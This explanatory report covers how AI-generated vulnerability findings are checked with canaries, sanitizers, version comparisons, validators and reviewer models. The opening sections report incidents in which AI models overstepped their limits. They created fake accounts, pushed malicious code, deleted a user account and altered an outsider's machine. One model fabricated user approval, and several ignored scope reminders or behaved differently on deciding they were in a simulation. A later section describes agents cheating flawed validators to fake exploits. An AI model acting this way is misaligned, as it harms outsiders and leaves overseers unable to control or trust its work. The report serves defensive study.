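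Anthropic warns against taking these rates as forecasts. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the numbers. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Whenever a model concluded that it was in a simulation, it was right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show what they would do on a system they believed was real.

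XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure instead of getting around a genuine obstacle. It released the other version, which staff found more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, because later experiments found less biased reasoning when training included more of these tasks.

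### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models arguably had good reason to think everything they could reach was simulated, because the prompt had told them they had no internet access. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions). In the September assessment, Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but it also regarded the models' behaviour as misaligned.

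The first explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic now says it should have been more cautious about treating as proof of what the models believed. In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original run may have been lucky.

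Almost all of this analysis comes from the company that built the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to run logs and staff for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, no findings from the investigation appear to be public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a related review METR published in October, is based solely on an internal Anthropic report from August, so it is not an independent check on what happened in the four runs.

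### How classifiers treat security code

AI companies try to stop attacks of this kind with usage classifiers, models that screen requests and actions and block those that look dangerous. Security code is hard to classify because it often has both defensive and offensive uses. A maintainer testing a library and a thief trying to rob its users may ask for the same exploit, and a classifier usually can't verify whether the person asking is authorised.

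Anthropic ran the classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on three of the incidents. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every run, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

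The classifiers would therefore have prevented the attacks, but they would also have ended the exercises long before anything went wrong. Many of the flagged turns came before the agent had reached the public internet, when it was doing what Anthropic had asked. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of its own security evaluations because they flag so much. Outside researchers doing similar authorised work with a released model can expect the same interruptions. If a classifier blocks the PoC, an agent may be able to describe a suspected flaw but not prove it, so the researcher has to build the test by hand or send the maintainer a weaker report. But these three runs were all openly offensive, so they don't show how often the classifiers stop milder work, such as a PoC that reads a planted canary.

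Exceptions for legitimate work also carry a risk. A separate classifier in Claude Code, which denies individual actions instead of ending the session, is told not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because the attack so closely resembled an ordinary exercise. AISI, as a trusted tester, can have the classifiers switched off entirely, and did so for the runs in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer.

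### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who receives code labelled "simulation" or "for testing only" can start by checking which destinations it contacts. For a PoC, the reviewer can read the code for addresses and run it in an isolated environment with no access to real systems. Checking an agent's whole session requires network records that the agent cannot edit. AISI discovered its incident this way, when its security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

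A list of destinations is not enough when the agent has legitimate reasons to go online. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so a connection to GitHub would have looked normal. But agents also created new accounts there, messaged strangers and made a malicious contribution to somebody else's project, which did not look normal. In the Anthropic incidents, agents published a package, deleted a user account and altered settings on an outsider's machine. Each of these changes is visible on the affected system, even if the agent described its work as a simulation.

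The reviewer can then compare the destinations and changes with the written scope, which should name the systems and accounts the agent may touch, the actions it may take and the person who gave permission. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did not include such limits, and Anthropic thinks clear ones would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Similarly, AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because the instruction had not seemed necessary.

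Since Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of scope after three turns, operators also need to enforce the limits outside the model. AISI is adding network controls to its exercises, along with live monitoring that can block actions outside the scope. Permission must come from the target's owner, in a record the agent did not write. Opus 4.7 inferred its permission from a matching name, and Fable 5.1 made up the user's approval in the case from Anthropic's September system card.

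## Checking a finding with ordinary code

An agent that writes both an exploit and the test for it can make the test pass without finding anything, as many of the PoC-Gym programs did. With a validator, the agent supplies only the evidence, and code the agent can't change checks it.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt set out this principle in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. "Offsec" is short for offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their flaws. XBOW had found that asking a model whether a vulnerability was real produced a very high rate of false positives. Letting agents run commands didn't solve the problem. In one example, an agent trying to read a target server's password file made a quoting mistake in its command and read its own machine's password file instead.

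Oke and colleagues measured how well agents judge their own exploits, using small practice programs whose real flaws are known. When a simple agent decided for itself whether its exploits had worked, only 19% of the flaws it declared exploitable were real. A more elaborate system that tried several lines of attack reached 42%. When a validator had to observe an exploit's effect on the target before a flaw was declared exploitable, 100% were real, which the researchers say follows from the design. That figure doesn't count real flaws the validator failed to confirm.

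### What goes in and what a pass proves

The right evidence depends on the kind of flaw. These are the main designs that XBOW uses for web applications:

| Claimed flaw | Evidence from the agent | What the validator checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor can read private files | The text of a canary | Does it match the string in a file outside the public folder? | The agent read a file that visitors should not reach |
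| A visitor can read the database | The text of a canary | Does it match the string in a test table? | The agent read from the database |
| One user can see another's data | The text of a canary | Does it match the string in a private field of another account? | The agent crossed the boundary between accounts |
| An attacker can run a script in the site's pages | A web address | Does a test browser show an agreed message on the target's own page? | A script supplied by the agent ran as part of the site |
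| An attacker can add commands to a database query | Two web requests containing different delays | Do the response times differ by the expected amount? | The database ran text from the request as a command |

XBOW's customer instructions, *Validate results with canary tokens*, explain how to set up the canaries. The customer generates a long random identifier and stores it somewhere the test account should not be able to reach. XBOW supplies a command for checking that the canary is in place. When the test begins, the software that coordinates the agents receives only the canary's location and a hash of its value. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and nobody can feasibly recover a long random string from it, so the agent can't copy the answer from its instructions.

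The agent might still find the canary somewhere else, so the instructions tell customers to keep canaries out of error messages, logs and any source code they share with XBOW, and to replace them after each test. One example is weaker than the rest because the expected value for a private account field is "admin-2@example.com", which an agent could guess. A random string would be better evidence.

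Canaries require the cooperation of the target's owner, because an outsider in a bug bounty programme can't plant anything on the company's servers. XBOW could use the browser and timing tests in these programmes because they don't need the owner's cooperation.

For a script injection flaw, the agent gives the validator a web address and, if the flaw appears only after login, a saved login session. The validator opens the address in a headless browser, which a program controls without displaying a window. It then checks for a pop-up that contains the agreed message and came from the target's site. A pass shows that the script ran on the target's site, but not how much damage it could do or whether a victim would ever open the address.

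The timing test works because database languages have a command that makes the database wait. The agent supplies two requests, one that should cause a one-second delay and one that should cause a five-second delay, and the validator sends both itself. If the database runs the injected commands, the second reply should take about four seconds longer. The validator has to compare the two delays because a busy server could also cause one slow reply. Repeating the pair makes a coincidence less likely. The agent can adapt its requests to the application, for example by encoding the command in the format the application expects, and the validator still measures the delay in the same way. *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (Ciccone, 2026) explains that XBOW uses a delay so that it doesn't have to download or change records.

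Repeated measurement matters even more when a website's normal behaviour varies. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a site to store an error page and serve it to other visitors. XBOW's validator first sends the ordinary request ten times and discards replies that vary without any attack. It then sends an altered request and checks whether an ordinary request now returns the error. It uses a random address for each test so that real visitors don't receive the error page.

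Passing any of these tests shows that an effect occurred, but the agent may have produced it through a different flaw from the one it reported. Oke and colleagues call their own validator "mechanism blind" for this reason. To confirm a particular known vulnerability, they also check that the successful request used the right page, kind of injection and login conditions. They omit this check when searching for flaws of any kind.

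### Three ways to test one file-read claim

Suppose an agent reports that a web server lets any visitor read any file on its disk. Dolan-Gavitt used this kind of claim to show how the choice of evidence affects the errors a validator makes.

The easiest evidence to collect is a well-known system file. Linux computers keep a list of user accounts in /etc/passwd, which every program on the machine can normally read. The agent supplies a web request, and the validator sends it and checks whether the reply looks like an account list. This needs no help from the server's owner. But these lists look similar on every machine, so a model can write a plausible one from memory.

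If the owner cooperates, they can plant a canary, which is a random string, in a file outside the folders that the web server publishes, such as /flag.txt. The agent passes only if it returns the exact string, which it can't produce from memory.

The most demanding evidence is a program that takes any file name and returns that file's contents from the server. The validator chooses the names after the agent submits the program, so a program containing a stored copy of /etc/passwd would fail as soon as the validator requested a different file.

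The following table shows what each test would conclude in five invented situations.

| What is true of the server | Well-known file | Canary in /flag.txt | Program for any named file |
|---|---|---|---|
| It returns any file a visitor names | Correctly accepts | Correctly accepts | Correctly accepts |
| It repeats text from the request, and the agent put a fake account list in the request | Wrongly accepts | Correctly rejects | Correctly rejects |
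| It returns private files, but only from the folder /etc | Correctly accepts | Misses the flaw | Misses the flaw |
| It returns any file, but the agent's program works for only a few names | Correctly accepts | Correctly accepts | Misses the flaw |
| Its owner intends every visitor to read every file | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts |

The well-known file produces the most false positives, and the general program misses the most real flaws. The canary falls between them, but what it catches depends on where it is placed. A canary in /etc would catch the flaw in the third row but might miss one that exposes only a different folder. An owner can miss fewer flaws by planting canaries in several folders.

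A team can also combine two tests by asking the agent to retrieve both /etc/passwd and the canary. If the agent retrieves only /etc/passwd, the result is worth reviewing by hand, because it could be either a fake or a real flaw with limited reach. Discarding such results automatically would keep fakes out of the reports, but it would also exclude the real flaws.

XBOW's agents found a real arbitrary file read flaw in a demonstration version of MapProxy, a program that serves maps. An agent returned the canary planted in /flag.txt, and XBOW then found the same demonstration running on public servers. Although the test was conclusive, the maintainers hadn't replied after 90 days and the flaw hadn't been fixed.

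*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) extends the canary to other kinds of attack. Its system creates a new secret for each test. To check a claim that an attacker can write files, the system gives the agent the secret and looks for it in a file on the target. To check a claim that an attacker can run code, it places a small script on the target that writes the secret to a file when run. If the file appears, the target ran the script, so the agent doesn't need to know the secret.

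### Memory errors and comparison between versions

A buffer overflow such as the one in the palette audit may not reveal any secret or even cause a visible crash. The extra bytes might overwrite something unimportant, and the program might keep running.

Developers find memory errors with detectors called sanitizers. When a developer compiles a program with a sanitizer turned on, the compiler adds checks around operations that read or write memory. If the program then reads or writes a byte outside the permitted block, the check immediately stops the program and prints the type of error and its location in the code.

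*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used sanitizers to score agents on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of the flaw and the source code from just before the repair, then submits an input file as its proof of concept. The scoring system runs the file on the program's unrepaired and repaired versions, and counts it only if it crashes the first but not the second.

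In one run, the target was GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. GraphicsMagick failed to check that one section of an animation file was at least five bytes long. The agent's first file left that section empty, and nothing happened. The agent then added one byte to the section, and the sanitizer reported that the program had read past the end of a memory block.

In CyberGym, the agent submits an input file instead of a program, so it can't use several of the tricks found in invalid PoCs, such as crashing its own copy of a function or printing a success message.

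Comparing versions can rule out a PoC that has found a real flaw. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 759 PoCs crashed the repaired program, so none counted as a success. The researchers ran all 759 on the latest versions of the software, and 35 still caused crashes. They analysed these manually and traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. They also found 18 official repairs that hadn't fully fixed the original flaw. A PoC that still works on the repaired version doesn't confirm the reported flaw, but a maintainer should find out why it works before discarding it.

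Sanitizers can't detect most flaws in an application's rules, because these flaws don't cause memory errors. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared vulnerable and fixed versions of software without relying on crashes. They built tests from 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. In a successful run, the agent logged in as one user, deleted another user's project, and confirmed that it was gone. The same exploit failed once the researchers added the ownership check.

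BountyBench also has a task in which agents may look for any vulnerability, so an exploit's target isn't known in advance. The scoring system prepares a separate patched version for each known flaw and runs the exploit against all of them. If the exploit fails only on the version that adds an ownership check, for example, it must depend on the absence of that check. The system separately tests whether the exploit has damaged data or made the server unavailable. An exploit for a flaw that nobody has patched would still work on every version, so it would not earn credit from this comparison alone.

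A crash that disappears after a repair proves that the bug exists, but not that an attacker can gain anything from it. Shakevsky and colleagues test separately for the bug and for a harmful attack. They scanned 50 widely used projects with automatically generated search rules and found 17,574 candidate bugs. Their system produced 1,212 proofs that a candidate violated a security rule in a test set-up, but only 510 proofs that an attacker could harm a realistic installation. For the operating system FreeBSD, it proved 180 bugs and three attacks.

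The other 177 FreeBSD bugs may still be harmful. The system may have failed to work out the attack, or the test installation may have lacked a setting that the attack needs. A maintainer could reasonably fix all 180 bugs while treating the three with proven attacks as more urgent.

### Why a failed exploit doesn't disprove a report

Maintainers already have many reports that lack a working PoC, and an agent can try to supply one. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AXE* on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical web application vulnerabilities that is separate from the smaller cve bench. AXE receives the type of weakness, the suspected lines of code, the full source code and a running copy of the application. One agent plans the attack, another looks up details in the code and a third sends the requests. Ordinary tests then check for an effect, such as a changed database record or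 a new file on the server.

AXE exploited 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities (30%) when it had five tries at each. Without the source code and the suspected location, it exploited 10%. A single agent given all the same information as AXE exploited 17.5%, so dividing the work among agents helped, though less than the information did. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably confirm more. But the researchers worked out the suspected locations by hand from patches and public reports, and real reports often point to the wrong place.

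Every vulnerability in CVE-Bench is real, so in all 28 of its failures AXE did not confirm a true report. The researchers set aside three failures that didn't suit the method, such as one involving an application whose source code was unavailable. They read the run logs of the other 25 and recorded what had gone wrong, sometimes finding more than one cause in a run.

| Cause of failure | Runs out of 25 |
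|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the vulnerability allows | 15 |
| Attacked the wrong part of the application | 11 |
| Failed to meet a condition, such as logging in or changing a setting | 11 |
| Built the request or its contents incorrectly | 6 |
| Repeated failed actions or ran out of attempts | 5 |

In three runs AXE assumed a defence that did not exist, and in two it declared a real vulnerability impossible to exploit before exploring enough of the code. In another run, it sent badly formed requests and took the lack of a useful reply as a sign that the application was defending itself. An agent can therefore be overconfident in ruling out a flaw as well as in reporting one.

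The validator can also be too narrow. AXE's tests require an agent to create a particular file to prove that it can write to the server. Sajadi and colleagues point out that a real flaw might allow files only under certain names or in certain folders, so an attack that uses it would fail the test.

The researchers also ran AXE on nine warnings that an ordinary code-analysis tool had produced for Letta, a platform for running AI agents. AXE produced working exploits for four. Three of these confirmed the same known vulnerability, and the fourth revealed a flaw that had no public advisory, although Letta's developers had already removed it from the latest version. The researchers inspected the other five warnings by hand and found no way for an attacker to reach the code, so AXE had failed on these because the warnings were false. On CVE-Bench, however, it had failed to exploit real vulnerabilities.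 A maintainer who saw only "no exploit found" could not have told whether the reported vulnerability was real.

If a tool confirms only 30% of true reports, its failure to confirm a report is weak evidence that the report is false. Suppose half of 100 reports are true and the tool confirms none of the false ones. It confirms 15, which leaves 85 unconfirmed reports, of which 35 are true. A failed attempt has reduced the chance that a report is true from 50% to about 41%. If the tool confirmed 90% of true reports, a failure would reduce the chance to about 9%. A maintainer therefore needs to know how often the tool succeeds on flaws known to be real before using its failures to close reports.

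That success rate also depends on how much information the tool is given. Oke and colleagues' system exploited 10 of 25 known vulnerabilities when given the type of flaw and the affected component, but only 4 when it had to find them itself. In one application, it found the vulnerable code but failed to establish that an attacker could reach it, because a safeguard elsewhere in the program made the code look protected.

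### How agents satisfied flawed validators

A validator is a program, so it can contain mistakes. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which agents passed XBOW's script injection test without finding a flaw. One of his slides reads, "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!", where "0day" means a previously unknown vulnerability.

In one case, XBOW had forgotten to restrict the type of address that its browser would open. An agent supplied an address that was itself a script, and the browser ran it and showed the expected message without involving the target website. In another, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that stops one website from interfering with another, and the agent used this gap to rewrite the browser's history. In the last case, XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's log in place of the pop-up, because some websites block requests containing the pop-up command.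 An agent got such a message accepted without injecting any script into the site.

All three validators checked for a sign of success that the agent could produce without exploiting the reported vulnerability. A random canary is harder to fake because the agent has to obtain a value it doesn't already know. If a test can't use a secret, the validator has to check what caused the effect as well as whether it occurred.

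Oke and colleagues run their agent on one computer and the target application and validator on another. Some attacks make the target connect to a listener, a program that waits for incoming connections. The network settings prevent the agent's computer from reaching the listener, so any connection to it must have come from the target. Shakevsky and colleagues apply a similar rule when an agent claims that it can make a server send requests on its behalf. They require the secret to arrive from the server, because the agent could send the secret itself.

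The test environment can also produce a false pass, even when the validator's code is correct. XBOW tested many applications that still had their default passwords, and agents collected "solves" by logging in as the administrator. XBOW had to change the passwords to make the tests meaningful.

Developers can look for these mistakes by testing the validator before they use it on agents. It should accept a working exploit, reject the same exploit on a repaired version of the software, and report nothing when there is no attack. They can also test it with fakes, such as a program that prints a success message or an address that runs its own script. This takes expert time, but one validator can check many findings. For example, Antiproof's test for running code can confirm nine of the ten types of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025, including faulty memory handling and command injection.

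### XBOW's results

To use its validators on a large scale, XBOW turned to Docker Hub, a public collection of software packaged so that anybody can run it. The company began with about 25 million entries and used their popularity, age and contents to pick out realistic web applications. It planted canaries and attacked each application 100 times for each type of flaw, including file reading, script injection and, where the application had a database, database injection.

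By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had received CVE identifiers. It had about 650 more issues to report. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

About six in ten of the reported vulnerabilities were script injections or open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor somewhere else. XBOW can check both with a browser. Only one report was of a database injection. The results are therefore strong evidence that validators can support a large search for certain kinds of flaw, but they include few examples of others.

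The talk's title includes the phrase "zero false positives", yet companies on HackerOne judged only 72% of XBOW's closed reports to be genuine. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different conditions. XBOW could plant canaries in the applications from Docker Hub because it ran them itself. On other companies' websites it sometimes had to use less certain signs of success, which Dolan-Gavitt notes produce more false positives in a classification of validators. A company may also reject a report of behaviour it considers acceptable, even when the PoC works as described.

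### Intended behaviour and access rules

A canary cannot show whether an application's owner meant to allow the access. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage devices whose web pages deliberately let users read any file on the device. If an agent retrieved a canary from such a device, the validator would accept the finding even though the agent had only used an intended feature. Somebody who knows the product would have to reject the finding.

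The same question comes up more often with access-control flaws. A customer might change a number in a web address and see another customer's invoice. The server returns an ordinary page, without a crash or an error. This is a vulnerability only if the first customer isn't supposed to see that invoice.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the problem in terms of two rules. For any request $q$, the intended policy $P(q)$ is either "allow" or "deny". The program's actual decision is $P_{\text{impl}}(q)$. The vulnerable requests are those that the program allows against the policy:

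$$\{q : P(q)=\text{deny} \text{ and } P_{\text{impl}}(q)=\text{allow}\}$$

A validator can test whether a program allows a request by sending it. Determining whether the program should allow it is harder, because many applications' intended policies aren't written down. A sanitizer can look for the same memory errors in every program, but policies differ between applications, so no general detector can cover them all.

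Once somebody has stated the rule, code can check it. Liu and colleagues did this for 46 known access-control vulnerabilities. To test whether one user can read another's record, they plant a random string in the record and look for it in the reply. The reply can't confirm an unauthorised change, because the server may return only "OK". For those cases, they put a random string in the attacker's request, and the validator checks the database to see whether it has replaced the victim's data. The validator also reads the record again through the application, then restores the original so that one test doesn't affect the next.

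XBOW used canaries for this purpose in 2025. People planted them by hand in places such as hidden pages and other users' private profile fields, and an agent found an access-control flaw in the project-management system Redmine this way. Somebody has to decide in advance which information is private, so the method finds only the violations that the canaries can reveal.

Some flaws allow an unauthorized action rather than unauthorized access to a record. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built validators for 132 vulnerabilities in business logic, the rules an application sets for users, permissions and procedures. In Graylog, which collects and searches computer logs, an ordinary user may create an access token for their own account. A flaw let that user create one for an administrator and then act with the administrator's powers. The server gave the same successful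 reply whether the token was for the user's own account or the administrator's.

The validator for Graylog records who made the request and whose token the server created. It reports a violation only if the two are different people, the requester lacked permission, and the server returned a real token. The researchers tested every validator with a known exploit on vulnerable and patched versions. They then reviewed all the agents' runs and found no false positives or false negatives, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove there were none.

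These checks corrected agents' mistakes about their own results. Misjudged results were the main problem in 14% of the failed attempts. On an application called UnoPim, for example, the model MiniMax M2.5 received the standard code for a successful web request and treated its attack as successful, although the page displayed a message that the user was not authorised.

Yang and colleagues knew each vulnerability before they wrote its validator. They started from the public advisory and the fix, used a model to help describe the forbidden action, and had people check the description. Someone searching for new flaws has no such description. Their method is more useful for checking that a known flaw stays fixed, or for testing a rule that the application's owner can already state.

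Muñoz (2026) explains in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* that XBOW uses a model to judge findings of unknown access-control flaws because no deterministic test exists for them. In the first version, the model listed arguments for and against each finding and then decided, without any information about how the application was meant to work. XBOW now has agents log in with different roles, such as manager and ordinary user, and record what each role can do in normal use. The model compares a suspected violation with those records.

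Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no figures. The records also describe what the application allowed, which may not be what its owner intended. If ordinary users can open one another's invoices from a normal menu, the exploring agents could record that flaw as expected behaviour. A written policy from the owner would give the model a better standard and let the owner plant canaries where the policy is clear.

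## Asking a second model whether a finding is real

A team without a suitable validator for a flaw can ask a reviewer model whether the finding is real. The reliability of its approval depends on the reviewer's error rates and on the base rate, the share of examined candidates that are real vulnerabilities.

### Why a good reviewer can pass mostly false findings

Dolan-Gavitt used the example of a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and about 10,000 who are healthy.

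Real vulnerabilities can be just as rare among an agent's candidates. Suppose an agent lists 10,000 suspicious places in a large program, and 20 of them are real vulnerabilities. A reviewer model accepts 90% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. It passes 18 true findings and 499 false ones, a precision of 3.5%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

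$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.9\times 0.002}{0.9\times 0.002+0.05\times 0.998}\approx 0.035$$

Before the review, the odds that a candidate is real are 1 to 499. The reviewer accepts 90% of real flaws and 5% of false ones, so its acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. The result is 18 to 499, a precision of about 3.5%. Catching every real flaw would raise the multiplier only to 20 and precision to 3.9%. Cutting the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 0.1% instead would raise the multiplier to 900 and precision to about 64%.

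A second reviewer with the original error rates also helps, but only if it makes different mistakes:

| Review | True findings passed | False findings passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, accepts 5% of false candidates | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| One reviewer, accepts 0.1% of false candidates | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| Two reviewers, the second catches half of the first one's false acceptances | 16 | 250 | 6% |
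| Two reviewers, the second repeats the first one's errors | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

These numbers depend on the reviewer model, its prompt and the evidence it sees. A model from another developer may make different mistakes. Telling the reviewer to try hard to disprove the finding may lower the false-acceptance rate. Reviewers who see the same incomplete evidence tend to make the same error. In the invented palette audit, ten reviewers who saw only read_palette could all accept the false finding, because a different function blocks the attack.

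Precision depends as much on the candidates as on the reviewer. If half of 100 candidates were real, the original reviewer would pass 45 true findings and two or three false ones, a precision of about 95%. A reviewer's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a list with a different proportion of real findings.

### How often models share mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between accurate models. Replacing two weak reviewers with two strong ones may therefore make their errors less independent.

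Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. In earlier research on other questions, the correlation among human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded work against a set of criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model.

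None of those tests involved security, but *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes using more than 80 agents to search OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for flaws. All ten agents assigned to one finding, including an arbiter that ran on a stronger model, confirmed it. The reported flaw would let an attacker send altered copies of an encrypted message and learn its contents from how the library responded.

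The agents had wrongly assumed that if an altered message passed one check, the library would have recovered the correct key. The library would instead recover a wrong key and fail at the next check, so the attacker would see the same reaction either way. A separate agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so there was no vulnerability.

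Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. Agarwal's agents all dismissed a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought an attack would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent told instead to look for ways to make the attack practical found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. The flaw was real and received a CVE number.

A reviewer model from another developer caught some of these shared errors. In the file-system library libfuse, Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, and found 3 bugs that the agents had missed. Across all the projects, reviewers from a second model family removed about five false findings that had passed the earlier reviews. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and never tested it with one part removed, so each part's contribution is unknown.

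The vulnerability-repair system *EviRepair* (2026) has a rule that agreement among agents is not evidence. Its reviewer is also not allowed to confirm a claim that only the original report supports. When a check fails, the reviewer names the missing or conflicting evidence and sends the responsible agents back to collect it.

### What "Sifting the Noise" measured

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured how many false alarms agents remove and how many real flaws they discard with them. The alarms came from four ordinary code scanners: CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern. The main test was the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a planted vulnerability. At least one scanner flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 programs without one, or 98.3%.

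One harmless program stores a visitor's text under one label and a fixed, safe text under another, then puts only the safe text into a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both warned that a visitor could inject a command, because they tracked the visitor's text into storage but not which label the program read back. A reviewer that reads the labels can dismiss the warning.

Xiong and Zhang ran three models inside three agent programs: Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent. For comparison, they also gave each model a plain prompt containing the file and the warning. The table shows the share of harmless programs that each combination still called vulnerable.

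| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

DeepSeek Chat did best without an agent program. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed the warning when given a plain prompt but, in SWE-agent, called the same code vulnerable. Its explanations show that it made this mistake because it looked for any weakness, such as error messages that reveal too much, instead of judging the warning.

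The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, also rejected 22% of the real vulnerabilities it finished checking (314 of 1,411). It rejected only about 1% of the database injections, but 77% of the weak encryption cases and 85% of the weak hashing cases. An agent can confirm a database injection by tracing through the code whether an attacker's text reaches a query. Recognizing weak encryption depends more on security knowledge, and the agent sometimes dismissed it as merely a departure from best practice.

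About half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable, so these error rates give a precision of about 93%. At the same rates, a model reviewing the 10,000 candidates, of which 20 are real flaws, would pass about 16 true findings and 629 false ones, a precision of 2.4%.

The next test used real Java projects. CodeQL produced 3,426 warnings about them, and the researchers drew a random sample of 50, of which 31 were false alarms and 19 were real. Four of the results show how much the balance between the two errors can vary:

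| Reviewer | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The totals vary because the results leave out a few runs. GPT-5 removed 93% of the false alarms but also discarded two thirds of the real flaws. The sample is small, and one researcher labelled most of it, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

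In the last test, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent reviewed 50 warnings about C and C++ code. The flaws had been fixed after the model's training ended, so it could not have memorised the repairs. The agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real flaws. With a plain prompt, the same model removed only 8 false alarms. Xiong and Zhang then added the files the agent had opened to the prompt, and the model still removed only 8. The agent's advantage therefore came from investigating in steps, using what it read in each file to help decide what to look for next.

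A review cost between 0.3 and 19 cents on average, depending on the combination. Reviewing 10,000 candidates with the combination that did best on the OWASP Benchmark would cost about $1,500. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting any of these agents discard warnings automatically. Newer models would probably do better than these three, which all date from 2025.

### Giving the reviewer something specific to check

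A reviewer can be more useful when it has an independent standard to compare with the code. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) tested this on mobile network software, which has detailed technical specifications. One agent proposed flaws, and another compared each proposal with the code and the specification. This cut the false findings from 62 to 19 and kept all 36 true ones. Discarding candidates whose proof of concept failed to trigger a flaw cut the false findings to 12. In those 12, the proof of concept crashed the program through a different flaw from the one reported.

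*ABSENTIA* (2026), a system that looks for broken access control, has no such specification. Its agents must instead name the rule a request should obey, the code that should enforce it, and a request that would break it. This requirement removed a third of the reports and raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%. However, another model did the grading, and a human expert reviewed only 73 findings, too few to confirm the improvement.

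### One model for, one against, one to decide

Some systems use separate agents to argue for and against a finding. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes one modelled on a court. A "security researcher" lists the possible vulnerabilities in a piece of code. A "code author" refutes each one or proposes a repair, a "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" gives the verdict.

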